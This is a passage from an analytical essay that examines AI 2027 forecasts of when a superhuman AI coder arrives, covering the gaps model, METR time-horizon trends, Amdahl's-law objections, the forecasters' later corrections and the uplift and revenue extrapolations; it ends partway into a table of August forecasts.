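He gave more weight to the seven-month figure because longer tasks are more like the work at this milestone. But it is the less reliable of the two figures, since at a 10% success rate a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the date by months.

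The lags could be too long for several reasons. Messier tasks in METR's set tend to be longer, and splitting the tasks at one hour does not remove this difference. Kwa and colleagues also chose features that they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the scores probably exaggerate the effect of messiness on AI. Messiness also does not always lower AI success rates. When they hid a report among files with meaningless names and gave a vaguer prompt, people took 53 minutes to find the answer instead of 24, but the AI model o1 succeeded in 50% of runs instead of 34% because it searched more widely.

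There is a stronger reason to think the lags are too short. They come from comparing tidy tasks with slightly messy ones, while the third milestone involves a month of work from a vague description. The measured penalty can't usefully be extended that far, because at 8 percentage points per point of messiness, moving from an average METR task to a research paper would lower the success rate by 47 to 95 percentage points. METR used a straight line only as a rough summary of the tasks it had.

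Even so, Jurkovic's median of three months is hard to defend. It is shorter than both lags and the 6 to 12 months from his other calculation. He expected training on easily scored tasks to carry over to other work, which is a reason for a low estimate, but none of his measurements support this.

#### FutureSearch's case for 18 months

Schwarz says FutureSearch disagrees most with Lifland and Jurkovic about feedback loops. His rough argument is that if a task takes a person six months, and researchers need that long to produce a training example or check an AI system's attempt, then building an AI system that can do such tasks can hardly take much less than six months. Researchers could prepare many examples at once, so this is the minimum delay for each round of training, however many examples it uses. Several rounds would take well over a year.

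The argument fails if AI doesn't need to train on six-month tasks. Lifland thinks long projects consist largely of smaller problems that require the same skills, so once a system can do long projects with clear feedback, doing them without it should not be very hard. FutureSearch agreed that good planning would help and that the restriction to AI research code makes the milestone easier. But it expected the work to involve dozens of people whose wishes conflict, change and go unrecorded, and a system would have to keep track of those wishes over months. Lifland partly agreed, because progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly surprised him and others, while its effects on real work had been smaller than he would have expected.

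### Coordination, specialisation and cost

All the forecasters expected the gaps in parallel projects and specialisation to take little time to close. Lifland and Jurkovic reasoned that companies can usually adapt a model to a particular use quickly, and that RE-Bench already overlaps heavily with real work on AI. Jurkovic added that AI systems will probably perform best on tasks relevant to AI research.

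An experiment by Kwa and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the small figure for specialisation. It compared how long regular maintainers and outside contractors took to fix recent problems in METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts. The models could use the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase.

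A factor of 5 to 18 in time is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings of the time horizon, or 7 to 12 months at three months per doubling. But the forecasters' medians for specialisation are only 0.4 to 2.4 months. The comparison covers only four small fixes, and Lifland argues that familiarity matters less on long projects, where a newcomer has time to learn the code. That is plausible for a month-long project, but an engineer with years on the same code would still have some advantage.

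After time horizon, cost and speed is the gap with the best data. Lifland started from Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. He judged that a 30-fold fall would take between 0.35 and 1.5 years, then widened this range in two steps to between 0.1 and 4 years. The second step was meant only to express more uncertainty, but it also lowered his central estimate from about nine months to under eight, because it halved the lower end and raised the upper end by only a third.

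FutureSearch expected prices to fall more slowly, by a factor of about ten a year. The forecasters also had to decide whether systems would become faster as they became cheaper. A system that gets cheaper by taking fewer steps also finishes sooner, but if each step costs less, the gain in speed can be small. In one of Lifland's examples, the price fell 300-fold while speed increased only 3.5-fold. FutureSearch considered an extreme case in which AI must become 30 times cheaper and, separately, 30 times faster. This is equivalent to a 900-fold fall in price, which would take about three years at a factor of ten a year. FutureSearch thought this case was too pessimistic.

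Both estimates start from a system that costs as much as a person. A simpler companion model extends the time-horizon trend directly to the superhuman coder. In that model, Lifland shortened this gap to four months because the systems METR tests were already several times cheaper and faster than people. But the first AI to do this work could be far more expensive than an engineer. Jurkovic thought it would probably need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper, though he acknowledged that companies might never let costs rise that far.

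### Gaps that nobody has listed

One critic of AI 2027 objected to the method of listing gaps, arguing that people are poor judges of what a job requires and so discover new gaps after AI has closed the ones they listed. Some kinds of work, such as judgement that depends heavily on context, may be impossible to benchmark. The critic also thought the list left out the most widely discussed gap, the ability to come up with new ideas.

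Lifland replied that coding does not seem to need much of that ability, and that AI already has some of it. The definition of a superhuman coder supports his answer, because it leaves the choice of research directions to people. On the general objection, he said it was usually clearer that solving earlier benchmarks would leave AI nowhere near the target. But he agreed that the history should worry forecasters, since people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well.

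The seventh gap addresses this objection by covering whatever remains after AI has closed the six named gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no calculation for it. It adds a similar percentage to the five named gaps after time horizon in all three forecasts: 29% for Lifland, 22% for Jurkovic and 31% for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's 14.7 months looks much more cautious than Lifland's 5.5 mainly because FutureSearch also thought the named gaps were larger.

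The history of the list provides a small test of whether an allowance of 20% or 30% is enough. The RE-Bench paper named four gaps, and Lifland's estimates for the three other than time horizon total about 10 months. The two gaps that he and Jurkovic added total almost 9 more months, an increase of over 80%, so a 30% allowance on the original list would have been far too small. The test is somewhat unfair because the larger addition, cost and speed, follows from the definition of the target and was not really a new discovery. Still, it shows that even a careful list can easily omit a gap that takes months to close.

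Schwarz's best guess for an unforeseen difficulty is communication between AI agents. Even on a narrow project such as speeding up one program, a team of agents has to choose an approach, divide the work and combine the results. None of the six named milestones describes this, although the fourth comes close.

### In sequence or together?

AI companies work on several gaps at once, and can train the same system on long tasks, large codebases and vague instructions. Schwarz notes that AI may close the gaps in parallel. A single new model could reach the second, third and fourth milestones on the same day, which would be consistent with their predicted order but leave no time between them.

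The model cannot represent this exactly, because a lognormal distribution never gives zero, so every gap after time horizon adds some time in every simulated run. Splitting one gap into two lengthens the forecast unless the forecaster makes both parts small enough to compensate. The simulation treats the difficulty of the gaps as correlated, so a run with one long gap tends to have others, but it still crosses the gaps one after another.

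Lifland and Jurkovic shrank the gaps to account for the overlap. The size of this adjustment can matter more than anything they measured. In his calculation for feedback loops, Lifland assumes that AI will already have covered 50% to 90% of the distance, which reduces the gap from 27 months to 6. The gap would be 13 months at 50% and under 3 months at 90%.

In METR's data, AI success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the less messy tasks, though they remained lower for the messier ones. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was slower or had levelled off.

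If that pattern continues, AI will complete month-long projects with clear feedback first, and the same projects without it after roughly the same delay as before. That delay is the right size for the feedback gap. Jurkovic's lags of 7 and 15 months already compare tasks of similar length, so they don't need to be reduced further for skills that AI picks up on the way to longer tasks. They suggest a feedback gap of about a year, which is longer than his or Lifland's median and shorter than FutureSearch's. Nobody has published a similar lag for large codebases or parallel projects.

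## Turning months of progress into a calendar date

The median gaps add up to 42.5 months for Lifland, 32.6 for Jurkovic and 74.6 for FutureSearch. Lifland and Jurkovic count their totals in months of progress at the 2024 pace, starting when RE-Bench saturates. To get a date, the forecasters had to combine seven very uncertain gaps into one total, then estimate how long that much progress would take if the pace of research changed.

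### Adding up uncertain gaps

When gaps are skewed toward long delays, as these are, the sum of their medians is usually lower than the median of their sum. For example, Lifland's median for feedback loops is 6 months, but the 80% interval runs from about 1 month to 45 months.

Suppose there are two gaps, and each takes 1, 3 or 9 months with equal probability. Each gap has a median of 3 months, so the medians add up to 6. If the gaps are independent, there are nine equally likely totals: 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18 months. The median total is 10, because one long gap makes the total long, and a short gap saves too little time to offset it.

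If the two gaps always have the same length, the total is 2, 6 or 18 months, and the median is back at 6. But the chance of an 18-month total rises from one in nine to one in three. So correlation between the gaps brings the median total closer to the sum of the gaps' medians, and makes very short and very long totals more likely.

Lifland and Jurkovic chose a correlation of 0.7 because they thought that if one ability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too. In each run, the simulation draws correlated numbers from a multivariate normal distribution, converts each to a percentile, and looks up the length of the corresponding gap at that percentile.

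If the gaps were perfectly correlated, Lifland's 80% interval for the total would run from about 6 to 295 months, the sums of the lower and upper ends. A correlation of 0.7 makes the interval somewhat narrower. A rough calculation that treats all seven gaps as lognormal gives a median total of a little over 50 months, compared with the sum of 42.5.

When a model's inputs are skewed, setting every input to its median can also give a different result from the median of thousands of random runs. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports the two figures separately and notes that they sometimes differ significantly.

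### How the pace changes

The forecasters assume that half of AI progress in 2024 came from more computing power for training and half from algorithmic progress, meaning better use of that computing power. AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half. Lifland and Jurkovic expected algorithmic progress to be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 by the time RE-Bench saturated. Once the superhuman coder existed, Lifland expected it to be 8.5 times as fast and Jurkovic 5.5 times. Between those two points, the rate of progress rises exponentially with the share of the total gap that AI has crossed.

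The figure for saturation started as Jurkovic's guess that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024. He expected agents that could saturate RE-Bench to be about twice as useful. The forecasters also thought that, because computing power is limited, a 50% rise in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%.

Later estimates roughly match this starting rate. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI makes coding at AI companies twice as fast. By the same conversion, that would speed up algorithmic progress by a little under 30%, which is within the forecasters' range. However, his estimate is largely a judgement, and the update also lowers the team's earlier figure for how much AI was helping when the AI 2027 scenario began.

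#### A simplified calculation

The overall rate is the average of the two halves. The middle of the 5% to 60% range is about 17%, so at saturation the overall rate is (1 + 1.17) / 2, or about 1.09 times the 2024 pace. When the superhuman coder arrives, Lifland's figure gives (1 + 8.5) / 2 = 4.75. If the overall rate rises exponentially from r₀ to r₁ as AI crosses a total gap of G months, then:

calendar months = G × (1/r₀ − 1/r₁) / ln(r₁/r₀)

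With Lifland's medians this is:

42.5 × (1/1.09 − 1/4.75) / ln(4.75/1.09) ≈ 20 months

This calculation is only an illustration. The original simulation draws its inputs at random and includes several other effects. If only the algorithmic half of progress speeds up exponentially while compute keeps its 2024 pace, crossing the gap takes closer to 22 months. In the 20-month version, the first half of the gap takes about 14 months and the second half less than 7.

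#### Later slowdowns and unreleased models

The simulation slows progress in later years. From 2029 it halves the growth rate of compute, because companies may be unable to keep raising their spending so quickly. If there is no superhuman coder by about 2028, it also halves the progress that comes from human researchers, because their numbers would be growing more slowly.

Halving the human contribution to algorithmic progress could also reduce AI's contribution. If AI multiplies what people do, total progress halves, but if AI's contribution is separate, only the human part shrinks. Lifland and Jurkovic take the geometric mean of the two results. For example, if algorithmic progress would otherwise run at 3 times the 2024 pace, the two assumptions give 1.5 times and 2.5 times, and the simulation uses about 1.9 times.

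A smaller adjustment makes the date earlier. The benchmark data come from public models, but the target is a system inside an AI company, which may be ahead of anything released. The forecasters estimate this lead at between a week and six months, with a median of 1.2 months, and subtract it from the date.

#### Comparing the illustration with the published dates

The next table applies the formula to all three forecasts, starting from the middle of each forecaster's saturation interval. It leaves out the later slowdowns and the lead of internal models, and it assumes that FutureSearch shared Lifland's speed-up figures.

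| Forecaster | Total gap at 2024 pace | Calendar months | RE-Bench saturates | Illustrative date | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 42.5 months | 20 | end of 2026 | August 2028 | December 2028 |
| Jurkovic | 32.6 months | 18 | start of 2026 | mid-2027 | 2027 |
| FutureSearch | 74.6 months | 36 | end of 2026 | end of 2029 | 2032 |

Using the median total of 52 months instead of 42.5 accounts for Lifland's remaining four months. Those 52 months take about 25 calendar months, ending in January 2029, or December 2028 after subtracting the lead of internal models. The exact match is partly luck, because this calculation still leaves out the slowdowns and the skew in the saturation date. FutureSearch's forecast differs by more than two years, probably because much of its longer gap falls after 2028, when progress slows in the simulation.

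The speed-up from AI matters more than any single gap. A critic who ran Lifland's simulation without it got a median about four years later. The delay is similar in the simple case. At the 2024 pace, AI would make 24 of the 42.5 months of progress by the end of 2028. If progress then continued at half that pace, the remaining 18.5 months would take 37 calendar months, and the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2032 instead of August 2028.

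### The published dates and the May revision

The full results, with 80% intervals in brackets, were:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps model, April 2025 | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Gaps model, May 2025 | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | not revised | not revised |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

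The appendix that compares Lifland's two versions labels them "Apr 2027" and "May 2027". These are misprints for April and May 2025.

The overall judgements allow for influences outside the model, such as geopolitics, and for the chance that the model is wrong. All three are later than the model's medians. Lifland made his about a year later, mainly to allow for unknown problems with the model. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate than December 2028.

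The year in the scenario's title, 2027, was also the single most likely year in Lifland's April version, not the median. The long tail of later dates put the median at the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared this most likely year with a later model's result using median inputs, which makes the forecasters' change of mind look larger than it was.

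Lifland's revision in May added 15 months to the median of the gaps model. The largest change, which added 8 months, was to assume that each doubling of total research effort gives the same amount of software progress, so further progress takes more and more work. New assumptions about how fast companies' research staff would grow added 4 months, and new assumptions about compute added 2.

Lifland also made two fixed inputs uncertain. This added 2 months for the share of progress that comes from software and 1 month for the rate at which time-horizon doublings speed up. Raising software's starting share from 50% to 55% made the date 3 months earlier, because AI can then speed up a larger part of the total. Letting the time-horizon trend start to accelerate partway through a run made it 1 month earlier. These effects add up to 13 months instead of 15 because each is imprecise by a month or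 two.

The 80% interval widened further, running from February 2026 to 2095. No superhuman coder had arrived by February 2026, which is weak evidence against the model because it assigned only a 10% chance to such an early arrival.

### Do bottlenecks limit the speed-up?

Steve Newman argued in his post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the forecast depended too heavily on AI accelerating research. The post led to a long discussion with Lifland, Kokotajlo and others, which began with a disagreement about what the months measured.

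Newman added up the median gaps and reported a total of between 30 and 75 months of "human-only, software-only" time. Lifland suspected that this was calendar time from April 2025 to the superhuman coder, because the numbers looked like the model's final results. Newman replied that he had added each forecaster's gaps separately, starting from RE-Bench saturation. Lifland accepted this and said the months assume the usual pace of progress, with neither the speed-up from AI nor the slowdown after 2028. He added that they are not software-only, since they include compute growing at its recent rate, and Newman corrected the post.

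If the months measured software progress alone, AI would speed up all of it, and the formula above would use 1.17 and 8.5 instead of 1.09 and 4.75. Lifland's 42.5 months of progress would then take about 16 calendar months instead of 20.

Amdahl's law comes from computing and describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

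The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. Newman gives the example of 200 research activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is little better than people at 10 of them, at least 1% of the work stays at its old speed, and research can never go more than 100 times faster. He argues that AI research includes many activities besides running experiments, such as cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs, and that some will be hard to automate.

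Newman mostly criticized the forecast for the period after the superhuman coder, when the AI 2027 team predicted speed-ups of 25 to 2,000 times. But if AI helps only by doing the same work faster, even Lifland's 8.5-times speed-up for the superhuman coder requires AI to speed up at least 88% of the work on algorithms.

The AI 2027 team replied that AI can also improve research by choosing better experiments. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up. Amdahl's law would then limit the speed-up to a factor of two, but if each experiment is three times as valuable, research can still progress three times as fast. Newman answered that progress is not simply the product of speed and quality. He also thought AI would learn to choose experiments well only long after it could run them.

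#### What the milestones already include

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the definitions of the milestones rule out most of the bottlenecks Newman had in mind. A superhuman coder must outperform human research engineers at engineering tasks in general, including any that would otherwise become a bottleneck. The next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, must do the same for research as a whole. Even where such a system is no better than a person, it works 30 times faster. Greenblatt thought computing power was the more serious limit, because experiments still need it however fast the researchers think. Kokotajlo agreed and said the analysis already accounted for the bottlenecks, though he remained very uncertain.

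A commenter offered another argument for large speed-ups. An AI company with only 300 mediocre researchers, all thinking 100 times more slowly than normal, would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, even with the same computing power. So a company with far better and faster researchers should progress much faster. This argument is persuasive only if the effect of researchers' quality and speed is about equally strong in both directions. The slow company would have idle computing power, while the fast one would soon have more ideas than it had the computing power to test.

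In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the original version of his objection. He accepted that a system meeting the definitions would not face these bottlenecks, but said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach. He particularly wanted to know how quickly AI was improving at messy tasks and tasks whose results are hard to check, and he asked someone to list everything that goes into producing a new model.

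Newman also cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo thought this was a reasonable criticism, since a forecast that lists the remaining steps resembles a plan, and people are usually too optimistic about plans. Lifland gave it less weight because he had been making the opposite mistake. In three years his median forecast for artificial general intelligence had moved from around 2060 to 2031, partly because AI kept beating his predictions on benchmarks.

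#### Speed-ups before the superhuman coder

Greenblatt's reply works for a system that has reached the milestone, but the date of the superhuman coder depends on how much AI speeds up research *before* then, when it still can't do everything the definition requires. In the illustration, these earlier systems alone shorten Lifland's 42.5 months of progress to 20 calendar months. If the overall rate stayed at its starting value of 1.09 until the end, the same progress would take 39 calendar months.

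Those systems have to be very useful. Lifland's first two gaps add up to 21 months, almost exactly half of the total. Once AI has crossed them, it can do month-long projects in large codebases, but only with clear instructions and tests to check its work. The exponential rule implies that algorithmic progress is by then more than three times as fast as in 2024. Under Amdahl's law, that is possible only if less than a third of the work still goes at its old speed. Choosing better experiments is unlikely to make up the difference, because these systems still need people to specify their projects. Greenblatt accepted that the objection applied to the speed-up at the superhuman coder stage, but doubted that this would change the final result much.

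### The errors acknowledged in December 2025

The forecasters later concluded that they had overestimated the early speed-ups. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a replacement for both AI 2027 models and compared it with the simpler of them, which extends the time-horizon trend directly. With Lifland's median inputs and an accelerating trend, the old time-horizon model had predicted the superhuman coder for January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. The five years came from:

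| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | about 1 year later |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a separate input | about 1 year later |
| Updated estimates, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year later |

The AI Futures Project said improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI. The third row concerns the limit Greenblatt had considered most serious. The old model treated researchers' labour as the only input to software progress, as if faster researchers would always have enough computing power for their experiments.

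The two years in the first row have more than one cause. The old model mishandled diminishing returns. Easier software improvements come first, so later ones take more work, but the model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the output of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast.

Under the rule Lifland adopted in May, a permanent increase in research output can speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose total research effort doubles every year and each doubling gives the same amount of progress. If AI then permanently doubles what researchers produce, progress at first runs at twice its old pace, then at 1.33 times after one year and 1.14 times after two, and eventually returns to the old pace. The lasting benefit is a head start of one year, whereas under the April model progress would have stayed twice as fast forever.

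The other cause was that the old model assigned intermediate systems a much larger speed-up than the new one does. In the old model, a system halfway to the superhuman coder had half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so a final speed-up of 8.5 would mean about 2.9 at the halfway point. A bug in the old code accounted for half of the difference between the two models' speed-ups, and the rest came from the old model's more optimistic method of filling in the values between today's AI and the superhuman coder. The two-year figure includes the combined effect of diminishing returns, the bug and this choice of method.

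The December comparison left out the gaps model because it was more complicated. That model also used an exponential rule for the speed-ups, so the same problems probably made its dates too early, though by how much is uncertain. In May, correcting for diminishing returns had added 13 months to the time-horizon model and 8 to the gaps model. If December's two-year delay is scaled by the same ratio, the gaps model's delay would be about 15 months. The May revision had already added 8 of those months, which would leave roughly another half-year to add to March 2030. Including computing power for experiments would make the date later still, so a corrected gaps model might have had a median of around 2031. Overestimating the speed-ups can hardly have shifted the date by more than four years, since removing them completely delayed it by that much.

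Lifland had already responded to some of these problems. According to the AI Futures Project, he moved his median for general AI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the timelines model. But in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder, a somewhat weaker target, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The replacement model had a similar problem. It treated the current pace of progress as the pace without any help from AI. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that this was becoming less true and made the predictions too early. AI's help had already caused part of the recent growth in time horizons, but the model attributed all of it to human research and then added AI's help again when projecting the trend forward.

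## Other ways of projecting the same interval

The gaps model needs a list of everything that RE-Bench leaves out. A simpler companion model works without one by extending METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon reaches a threshold. A higher threshold allows for the extra difficulty of real work. Some later forecasts extrapolate a measure of real work, such as how much AI speeds up programmers. A reader can also estimate the interval from survey answers about two milestones by subtracting one date from the other.

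### Asking for a higher score

Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on the real projects of an AI company. Because METR's tasks are tidier, he set the threshold on them at ten years. The gap has become a factor of 20 in the horizon:

log₂(10 years / 6 months) = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 doublings

How long that takes depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Delay added by the higher threshold |
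|---|---|
| 3 months (the gaps model, after saturation) | 13 months |
| 4 months | 17 months |
| 4.5 months (Lifland and Jurkovic, early 2025) | 19 months |
| 7 months (METR's trend since 2019) | 30 months |

Both models treat cost and speed as a separate gap. Without that gap and the time-horizon gap, the medians on Lifland's list add up to about 18 months, so he made nearly the same allowance for the messiness of real work in both methods. The agreement is weak evidence that the allowance is right, because the same person made both judgments.

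These figures use a constant doubling time. The AI Futures Project, which Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to, prefers a trend that speeds up. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, which it can never become with a constant doubling time. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 70 minutes, about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total.

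| Threshold | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 44 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 63 months | 35 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

If doublings accelerate, raising the threshold from six months to ten years adds six months to the projected interval, compared with 19 without acceleration. The right threshold depends on how much harder real work is than METR's tasks, so estimating that difference accurately matters mainly to forecasters who don't expect acceleration.

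METR's trend steepened after 2024, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned against reading this as the start of such an acceleration, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to accelerate in this way. He also had another explanation, that companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks that a program can score) and could not keep increasing that spending at the same rate.

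### A threshold of one year or 125

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 still uses a threshold for METR's horizon, but it extrapolates the horizon against effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. This lets the model account for slower growth in compute and for AI's help with research. Its target is the automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI project's whole coding staff. The forecaster guesses what horizon this requires, and the model calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach it.

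Kokotajlo wasn't comfortable with that guess, and wondered whether the required 80% horizon might be as short as one month or as long as 100 years. Replacing the accelerating trend with a steady one moved his date from 2029 to 2034, although a steady trend with the more recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030. He also noticed that METR had tended to time more skilled people on the longer tasks, and that a model can do strictly better on some tasks but get a lower horizon because of how METR fits the curve. He doubted that either problem mattered much in practice.

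In April 2026, after the release of Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one, as AI Futures Project reports. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months. Lifland, who had settled on 4.5 months, required 125 years. In a reply to a reader, published by the AI Futures Project, he changed Kokotajlo's settings to his own one at a time:

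| Settings | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| With a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| Also with a required horizon of 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 |
| Lifland's | November 2029 |

The two thresholds are seven doublings apart. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the interval would be 31 months, but in the model it is only 14 because the doublings have become much shorter by then.

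Lifland thinks he and Kokotajlo disagree for two main reasons. Kokotajlo expects an automated coder to need less reliability than Lifland does, and he thinks its tasks take people less time, partly because the two count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel. Kokotajlo also argues that AI only has to automate tasks that are long enough for their automation to make it improve quickly, after which its horizon stays ahead of whatever it needs to do next. Lifland said he didn't fully understand this argument.

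Whether work can be done in parallel matters a great deal at these lengths. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, points out in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that an hour of debugging can't usefully be divided among several people, whereas a month-long project splits fairly easily and a project of several years nearly always should be split. Few pieces of work are year-long tasks in the way that fixing one bug is an hour-long task. If long projects were just collections of shorter ones, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks, about a twenty-fourth of Kokotajlo's working year, could keep working on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the parts.

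Cotra doubts that a long project can be fully split among workers who know nothing of the whole, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more records than human teams do. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, rather than one person. The two measures are about the same for the tasks METR has used so far, but they could soon diverge. If much of the difference between Lifland's 125 years and Kokotajlo's one year is work that a team would divide among its members, the two estimates may be closer than they look.

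### Is the trend exponential at all?

Every threshold forecast depends on the trend continuing well past METR's longest task. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau fits METR's data just as well. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, as Lifland and Jurkovic had done with RE-Bench scores.

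Kwa and colleagues had also tried such a curve and reported that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise that error, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models as much weight as late ones.

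Newer models provide a better test of the simple logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. The record that month was below the 2 hours 17 minutes that GPT-5 reached in August, so the ceiling can hardly be much above four and a half hours. Opus 4.6 was released in the same month as the paper. METR estimated it at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval starting at 5.3 hours, so the curve was wrong almost as soon as it was published.

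Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components that is harder to dismiss. It treats a system's horizon as the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, meaning the training that OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024 to make models work through a problem before answering:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each component contributes, and each component follows its own S-shaped curve. They prove that a product of such curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, can look exponential for a long time, because a new component starts growing quickly as an older one levels off. Growth stops when there is no new component. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

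METR cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so there is no good horizon data from the period in which the two forecasts differ. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they mainly want to show how fragile the extrapolation is. They are right that it is fragile, for the same reason that RE-Bench's ceiling was so hard to locate. But their fit is not a reason to expect a plateau in 2026. That depends on whether AI companies find another improvement as large as reasoning, which Ge and colleagues leave to others to judge.

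### Extrapolating how much AI helps

In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would rather extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, if it had been measured every six months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of August 2026 added this method despite the lack of good measurements, because of the two weaknesses of the horizon method already described. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and disagreement over acceleration leads to vastly different dates.

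An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to automated coder = D × log₂((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 now, 20 at the automated coder and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows where the uncertainty lies:

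| Change | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | about May 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Target uplift is 32 | September 2028 |

The values in the table come from the update. The uplift of 4 is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. The full AI Futures Model puts the target at 32. The staff surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo's own figure is even longer because he partly deferred to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

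METR measures current time horizons, but the forecaster has to guess what horizon an automated coder needs. In uplift forecasts, the starting point is more uncertain than the target. Raising the target from 20 to 32 delays the projected date by less than four months, while the range of plausible values for uplift today shifts it by more than two and a half years. Better studies could narrow that range, but no study of present systems can settle whether an automated coder needs a time horizon of one year or 125 years.

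A steady doubling time is a simplification. In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve with a ceiling above 100%. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding task better than AI. Because the curve is still rising when it crosses 100%, uplift grows faster than exponentially as the automated coder approaches.

#### Revenue as a measure of usefulness

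The August forecasts also use the revenue of the leading AI developer, on the reasoning that customers pay for what AI can really do. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project described an earlier, cruder version that extrapolated revenue until it reached the size of the world economy. Revenue of $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031. This calculation does not identify the revenue at which a particular ability arrives.

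The newer version ties revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so the formula implies tenfold growth every year. The forecasters expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold growth as their median for the current rate. They then guessed what revenue would be when an automated coder first arrived. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in that guess moves the projected arrival by about 15 months.

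Revenue also doesn't separate the capability gap from the adoption lag. It can rise because AI becomes more capable, because more firms use it, or because a company gives customers a larger share of its computing power. The forecasters acknowledge that the formula leaves out changes in that share and in profit margins.

Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. This is weak support, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the forecasters concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The three forecasters certainly did not agree with each other. Their overall judgements in August, on the assumption that nothing but technical limits slows AI companies down, were:

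| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
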